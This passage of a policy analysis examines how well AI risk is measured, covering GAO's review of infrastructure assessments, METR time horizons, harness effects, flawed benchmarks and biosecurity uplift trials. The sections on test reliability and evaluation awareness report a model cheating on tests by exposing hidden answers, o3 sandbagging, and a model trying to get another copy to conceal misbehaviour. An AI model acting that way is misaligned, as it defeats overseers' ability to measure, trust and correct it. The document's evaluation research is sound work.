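The federal government has tried to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. President Biden's 2023 order gave nine agencies 90 days to report on the sectors they oversee. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 assessments. None measured both the magnitude of a possible harm and its probability, and only one identified the likelihood of any risk.

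The agencies did better on the parts that didn't need numbers. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks. But ten didn't connect these measures to particular risks, and the other seven did so only partly. GAO thinks this was partly because nobody had worked out how large the risks were. Without those estimates, an agency can't tell which measure to fund first.

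The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. The Department of Homeland Security hadn't asked them for likelihoods in its guidance either, and a revised template from August 2024 still didn't fully cover them. The department agreed to fix this and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, although President Trump had by then revoked the order that required the assessments. The new completion date was 31 March 2027. Homeland Security explained that the administration had paused work under an earlier infrastructure memorandum while it reviewed federal policy.

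GAO's finding is about what the agencies wrote down in early 2024, so it doesn't prove that they couldn't have made an estimate. An agency could also easily satisfy GAO with a percentage based on little evidence. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told the auditors that historical data was limited and might remain so. Even a good assessment of the kind GAO wants wouldn't settle whether to restrict a model, because it would show how likely and how bad an AI-related harm is, but not how much of that harm would happen even if the model were restricted.

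### Measured, estimated and assumed

This is the position in late 2026, as far as public evidence goes. The intelligence agencies may have better estimates, particularly of attempts.

| Term | Best current source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts a year | Police and intelligence records; developers' records of misuse | Partly observed for cyberattacks, mostly assumed for biological attacks |
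| p₀, chance of success without the model | Groups without the model in uplift trials; comparisons of other models by CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI | Measured for stand-in tasks, assumed for whole attacks |
| p₁, chance of success with the model | Groups with the model in uplift trials; simulated attacks such as those by UK AISI and CAISI | Measured for stand-in tasks, assumed for whole attacks |
| L, loss per success | Records of past attacks and epidemics; expert surveys such as the one in The Strategist | Observed for past events, estimated by experts for unprecedented ones |
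| Lag of open-weight models on cyber | Epoch AI, October 2026: six to seven months | Measured on benchmarks |
| China's overall lag | CAISI, July 2026: about six months for GLM-5.2 | Measured on benchmarks for released models, unknown for unreleased ones |
| Size of AI risks to critical infrastructure | GAO, December 2024 | Not fully evaluated in any of the 17 assessments |

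## How far test results can be trusted

Most of the measurements available to officials come from capability tests, so a fault in a test carries over into any estimate of harm based on it. The government may restrict a harmless model if its score is too high, or fail to restrict a dangerous one if its score is too low. Officials therefore need to know whether a fault raises or lowers the score, and by how much.

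### Tests that are too easy for the best models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then makes six attempts at each, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, the curve has the form

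chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

This method needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. In May it added a warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. To see why, suppose a model solves 80% of the 16-hour tasks and the set contains nothing longer. The horizon, where success drops to 50%, then lies beyond the data and depends on the slope, b. It is 64 hours if b is 1 and 161 hours if b is 0.6. On an ordinary percentage test, a ceiling like this makes the best models look closer together than they are,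 but METR's curve can make the gap look either too small or too large.

Cheating makes test results even harder to trust. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

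Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success overestimates that ability if it couldn't. A security official might care about the cheating itself, since a model that gets at a hidden answer key has shown some skill at getting around a computer's controls. That is a good reason to report cheating separately instead of including it in the score.

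METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond its leading rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is an inference, and OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied the other benchmark scores. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

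METR is trying to raise the highest level of ability its tests can measure. On 20 November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. It is harder for models to reach the top score on tasks like this, but people have to mark them, and two markers may disagree.

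### What an hour on the test is worth

Even below the ceiling, a time horizon is easy to misread. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An official who extends a straight trend line through those points may be wrong to read it as a steady gain in ability.

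METR's hour figures probably also overstate what the models can do. The people it hires to do the tasks lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, so they take longer and the tasks look harder than they are. The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison between test results and real work. In October, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These figures would put the length of task that agents complete half the time at a few hours at most, well below the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that benchmark horizons dramatically overstate what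 AI can do in practice.

The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differ and the agents may have used different models. It is also better evidence about research than about attacks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for serving models to users, so success depends heavily on the kind of work. An attacker can usually tell at once whether attack code has worked, as agents can on METR's tasks, while someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks to find out. Benchmark scores therefore probably overstate a model's practical value more for laboratory work than for hacking.

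### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see, remember and do.

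With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
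|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had similarly found in July that two settings, which retain reasoning and condense conversations, tripled its scores without retraining (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

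People who compare scores from different harnesses can badly misjudge progress. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a nearly thirteenfold increase, but GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the Standard harness and Astra's score came from a different one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold increase.

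A weak harness lowers a model's score, but a harness can also raise it by doing part of the job for the model or supplying help that real users wouldn't have. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own software, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An attacker would have tools too, so the combined performance is often the more relevant figure for security.

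Suppose a law covered every model that scored at least 80% on some test. Astra would be exempt under one harness and covered under the other. A developer wanting to avoid review would prefer the weaker harness, and an official wanting to restrict the model would prefer the stronger one. The law would have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, or whoever ran the test would in effect decide which models the law covered.

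Lawmakers could require one standard harness for every company. This would be fair and easy to audit, but it could miss abilities that users get by connecting the model to better software. Lawmakers could instead require the best set-up anyone has found within a stated budget, say $50,000, which is closer to what a determined attacker would use. A model could pass in March and fail in July because somebody had written a better harness, so the government would need to retest models it had already cleared. Testers would also need the developer's help, since the features that lifted Astra's score were OpenAI's own.

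ARC Prize now reports both scores. A security agency could do the same, using the standard score to compare companies and the best score to decide which models need review. If Executive Order 14409's scheme has a rule about harnesses, it is in the framework that the White House hasn't published.

### Wrong answers and leaked ones

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping the sound ones. In February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems in the set that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of those 138 problems were seriously flawed.

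Some tests required details that the instructions left out. One problem called for a new function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. Flaws like this lower scores. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

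Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce a human programmer's fix or exact details of the wording for at least some problems, so that material was evidently in their training data. Because overly strict tests lower scores, the two errors can offset each other, leaving a score that looks about right but measures memory as much as skill.

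OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited this test as well. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

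If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, and models may have passed others by a lucky guess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

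Private test questions can still contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and only twelve are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the count rose to 42% of the original 350, with 135 corrected and 12 deleted, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so the questions aren't equally private for every developer.

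A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because it marks correct answers as mistakes. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact, though it is a marketing agency's post and so a fairly weak source. If the post is right, faulty questions do less damage to a comparison between models than to a fixed threshold. A law with a threshold of 80% could have covered additional models on the day Epoch AI published the corrections, even though no model had changed.

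These benchmarks measure skill at programming and mathematics, not how dangerous a model is. But experts had checked them unusually carefully, and many outsiders had used them for months or years before anyone found how many questions were faulty. Far fewer people see a classified benchmark, so its faults could go unnoticed for longer.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single experimental training run. Researchers usually look for such awareness in a model's written reasoning, so they miss any that the model doesn't write down.

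In June 2026 METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR did not report how often this happened, so its report can't show whether the problem has become more common since 2025.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most if it leads to *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer some incorrectly. Sandbagging lowers a capability score. In a safety test, awareness makes the model look safer than it is, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will still pass.

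Testers can try to hide the signs that a model is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a run of 40 hacking challenges in which the researchers told the agents that they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but not that the tasks were an evaluation. A model could still guess, because the challenges involved finding a secret string, and few real computer systems contain one that was put there to be found.

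METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, which suggests that the monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But in one incident the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR says it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which is true from ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

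### Checking every step

An AI agent may take thousands of steps before a grader records a pass or a fail. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine the whole *log*, the record of the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Without the log, evaluators can't tell whether an agent passed by solving the problem or by finding the answer online, or whether it failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool didn't work. In one of their examples, an agent considered deceiving its evaluators but then answered honestly. Its final answer would look the same if it had never considered deception.

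Researchers looked for faulty tasks in a test that simulates an airline help desk, where an agent has to follow company policy while handling customers' requests. They searched for tasks that nearly every model failed, then checked those by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors, such as a policy that contradicted the official answer. The researchers scored 13 models by the share of tasks each would complete in all five of five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the search targeted tasks that most models failed. But the hand checks confirmed that the tasks were faulty, so the original score clearly understated what the models could do.

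The logs also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times more likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy, which would matter to an official comparing the two models' safeguards.

Critics answer that long logs take a lot of work to read and that evaluators need AI models to read them, which adds a new source of error. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the AI's judgments. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, human reviewers agreed with the AI-assisted review about the type of fault in 74% of cases. This suggests that AI-assisted review is good enough to find problems, but a person should check its findings before the government restricts a model because of them.

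If a reviewer confirms from the log that a model broke into a test system, officials know that it can do so under those conditions. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Officials should therefore be slower to clear a model on a low score than to investigate one on a high score.

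### Private questions, more tasks and repeated runs

Held-out tests, like those in NIST's testbed, are a good defence against leaked answers. But they don't fix a bad answer key or a weak harness, and they make both harder for outsiders to find. The questions can also leak during the test, because the tester may have to send them to a company's servers. For its private tasks, METR uses open models only through providers that agree not to retain data.

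NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy would prevent some overconfident claims, but a margin of error covers only the uncertainty included in its calculation. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 to 40 hours, but counting cheating as success gave 270 hours. An official who saw only the interval would not know how much the result depended on whether cheating counted as success.

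Repeated runs remove only part of the effect of luck. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of success on each mixed task is 50%, the average score on 30 tasks in these proportions, run once each, has a standard error of about 9.1 percentage points. Running each task six times reduces it only to 7.8, because repeating a task that the agent always fails adds no information. Running 60 tasks once each reduces it to 6.5, with a third as many runs. Testers who want a more precise score should usually write more tasks, although good tasks are expensive.

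Repeated runs are more useful for showing how reliable a model is, and here the right measure depends on the user. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

while its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

An airline needs to know how often a model succeeds on every one of several tries, because every customer matters. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, so a threshold for hacking should be based on how often the model succeeds at least once. The same model could look useless by the first measure and dangerous by the second.

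METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its tasks, repair the ones that break and have people review suspected cheating. Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days, enough for two to four such rounds at most, and testers may need the first round to discover that their harness was limiting the model's performance.

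## The evidence on biological and chemical weapons

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities, according to an essay by Luca Righetti for METR (2026). But to make a weapon, someone would also have to ask the model the right questions, notice its mistakes, do the work by hand and obtain the materials. Researchers have tested some of these steps with volunteers and harmless substitutes. For chemical weapons, much of the public evidence still comes from question-and-answer tests.

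### A trial in a physical laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result.

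For eight weeks, the participants worked in four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, but no protocols and no training beyond safety and the general use of AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

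The models look somewhat better on partial progress. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of the DNA task.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure.

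### What the numbers permit

That interval runs from AI making a novice about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps because bad advice wastes time, to making success more than twice as likely. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1, so AI is more likely to help than not, though a tenfold gain is very unlikely.

That range is still wide for an official. With ten attempts a year and a 2% chance of success without AI, the formula for added harm gives between 0.05 fewer and 0.32 more successful attacks a year. Even this estimate assumes that the gain at one task applies to a whole attack, which nobody has tested.

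The bare comparison of four completions with five is weaker evidence still. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and they recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. With so few completions, the trial could easily miss a smaller one. Suppose AI doubled the odds of finishing, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the internet group they were

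0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.07

Doubling the odds of success to 0.14 gives a chance of success of 0.14 / 1.14, or about 12%. The researchers calculated that a trial like theirs would detect such an improvement only 36% of the time. Even if AI nearly doubled the number of novices who finish, almost two out of three such trials would therefore report no significant difference.

The result is decent evidence against a very large effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports only "some confidence there was not a large effect" on the core tasks. An official who cited the trial as proof that the models were safe would be overstating its findings.

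### Who took part, and which models they used

The trial's participants were novices. A trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, would use a model differently. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, points out that the trial directly addresses only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. A trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit experts and to define success at original research.

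Experts may also be the more pressing concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't show that any of them wanted a weapon, but the trial would have excluded these scientists.

Some features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it can be. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells might have helped the model diagnose the problem. People may get better at using the models with experience, though participants who used them more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

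Other features made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, buy anything, or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the DNA task was simpler than its real equivalent. The trial therefore can't show how often a novice would succeed at the whole process, with or without AI.

The models have also changed. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reanalyzes the study using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer.

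The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so lack of practical experience seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case 41% is too high for the group as a whole.

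Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice at this stage and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, but old transcripts can't show what the participants would have done with better advice. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

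Developers have also made their tests more like laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. The test can expose planning errors, but it does not involve a novice or a real cell culture.

### Tasks on a screen

AI helps novices far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using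 the models' full ability.

Anthropic's experiments follow a similar pattern. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), the company found no evidence in 2024 that Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. The 2024 experiment also used an older model, so the change of model may explain part of the difference between the two results.

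Question benchmarks resemble an attack less, because no person takes part. Many have also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that experts think matter more for real risks. An average over all the tasks can therefore understate progress on these difficult ones.

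### DualChem

On 28 October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test and the first benchmark from its partnership with the US government's CAISSI. Experts compiled its 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover ordinary chemistry that people could use for good or harm, such as how to design or make a molecule. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

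DualChem is a held-out test, which makes leaked answers unlikely. With 600 questions, chance moves a score by only about four percentage points either way, and the gap between typical and top models is too large to be luck. CAISSI can use the benchmark to compare a new model with older ones and see which kinds of chemistry it has improved in.

An official can't calculate uplift from these scores alone, however, because that also requires knowing how the same kind of person would score without the model. A model that scores 67% adds little if a novice with a search engine would get 60%, but it could add a great deal if the novice would get 10%. Even that comparison would only measure how well people answer questions. A novice might act on the model's first wrong answer, which a skilled chemist could spot and discard.

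In DualChem, Scale also found that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't. This matters mostly for models without a separate filter to block such answers.

The choice of comparison matters as much for trials with people. Hong and Zhang compared AI with the internet, but a would-be attacker can also download a model. The developer of the Beam model ran an uplift study against a comparable open model and found no gain, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Beam's marginal contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial". This is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, but if each new open model adds a little to the last, the total may grow considerably while every developer truthfully reports a negligible contribution.

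### How Anthropic applies its thresholds

Developers usually have to decide on safeguards before anyone can run a long trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it described when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

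Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June, but with a stronger warning. It called the decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later that September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explained that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

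The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, reports some of the tests behind such decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes its account of an exercise in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours, some of them on viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the virus scenario, 13 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Anthropic also found that the model cited loosely relevant research and overestimated how original its ideas were.

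Only some of this evidence is measured. The feasibility scores are expert ratings of work the teams produced. The 15-day figure and the participants' statements are opinions about what would have happened without the model, which a control group could have tested. The conclusion that the model can't replace a rare expert is a judgement based on all of this evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with it but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. Unless Anthropic sets that score in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a small rise in feasibility, say from 3 to 4, would matter.

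MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the decision depended mostly on exercises with people, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated advice. These failings are relevant to CB-2 because strategic judgement is much of what a rare expert contributes. They are also harder to score consistently than answers to a list of questions.

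Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold during the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks company policies, CB-2 used to be about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. Anthropic adopted it before deciding that Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, fell short of CB-2.

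Officials shouldn't read "CB-1 reached" as a finding that many more novices can now make weapons. Claude Opus 4 was among the models that developers put under extra safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. It was also among the models used in Active Site's trial, which found no significant uplift. The precaution and the trial result can both be right, because Anthropic asked whether the danger was possible, while the trial measured the average uplift for one group of people.

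The precaution affects legitimate research. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, and organisations that need fuller access must apply for it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks did not improve security.

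### Forecasts in place of data

Nobody can run a trial to find out how often AI would lead to an epidemic, so researchers have asked for forecasts. The largest such study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

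Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but o3 already did when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

They then made the opposite mistake about the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome of Active Site's trial before they knew the results:

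| Forecast or result | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only four completions, the true rate for people with AI could plausibly be as high as 13%, but not 27%. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners.

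After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The initial 0.3% is surprising because Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had matched the virologists. If the experts' earlier forecast had held, the median should have been nearer 1.5%. The two surveys used different panels, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but the gap still suggests that people don't revise their estimates as much as they expect to. Individual forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

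A model of the risk can at least show which assumptions matter. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the rise in probability gives

12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

deaths per epidemic. Somebody who accepted the probabilities but expected an epidemic to kill 100,000 people would get 850 deaths a year instead. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and produced similar medians, with high uncertainty.

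The forecasts may be more useful for comparing precautions. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The exact figures are doubtful, but the experts evidently thought those measures would remove most of the added risk.

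### Small uplift or late measurement

People who see little danger can cite the only large laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from AI even with the safety filters off. The result surprised most of the forecasters and showed that a model's success on expert questions doesn't necessarily enable a novice to succeed in the laboratory. Until someone measures a larger effect, skeptics can reasonably argue that the case for severe restrictions rests on extrapolation.

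People who are more worried reply that the trial measured models that are now more than a year old and that better advice would remove some of the obstacles. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue that attackers' inexperience offers weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But that group worked without AI, so the result also suggests that some of the danger exists whether or not the government restricts a model.

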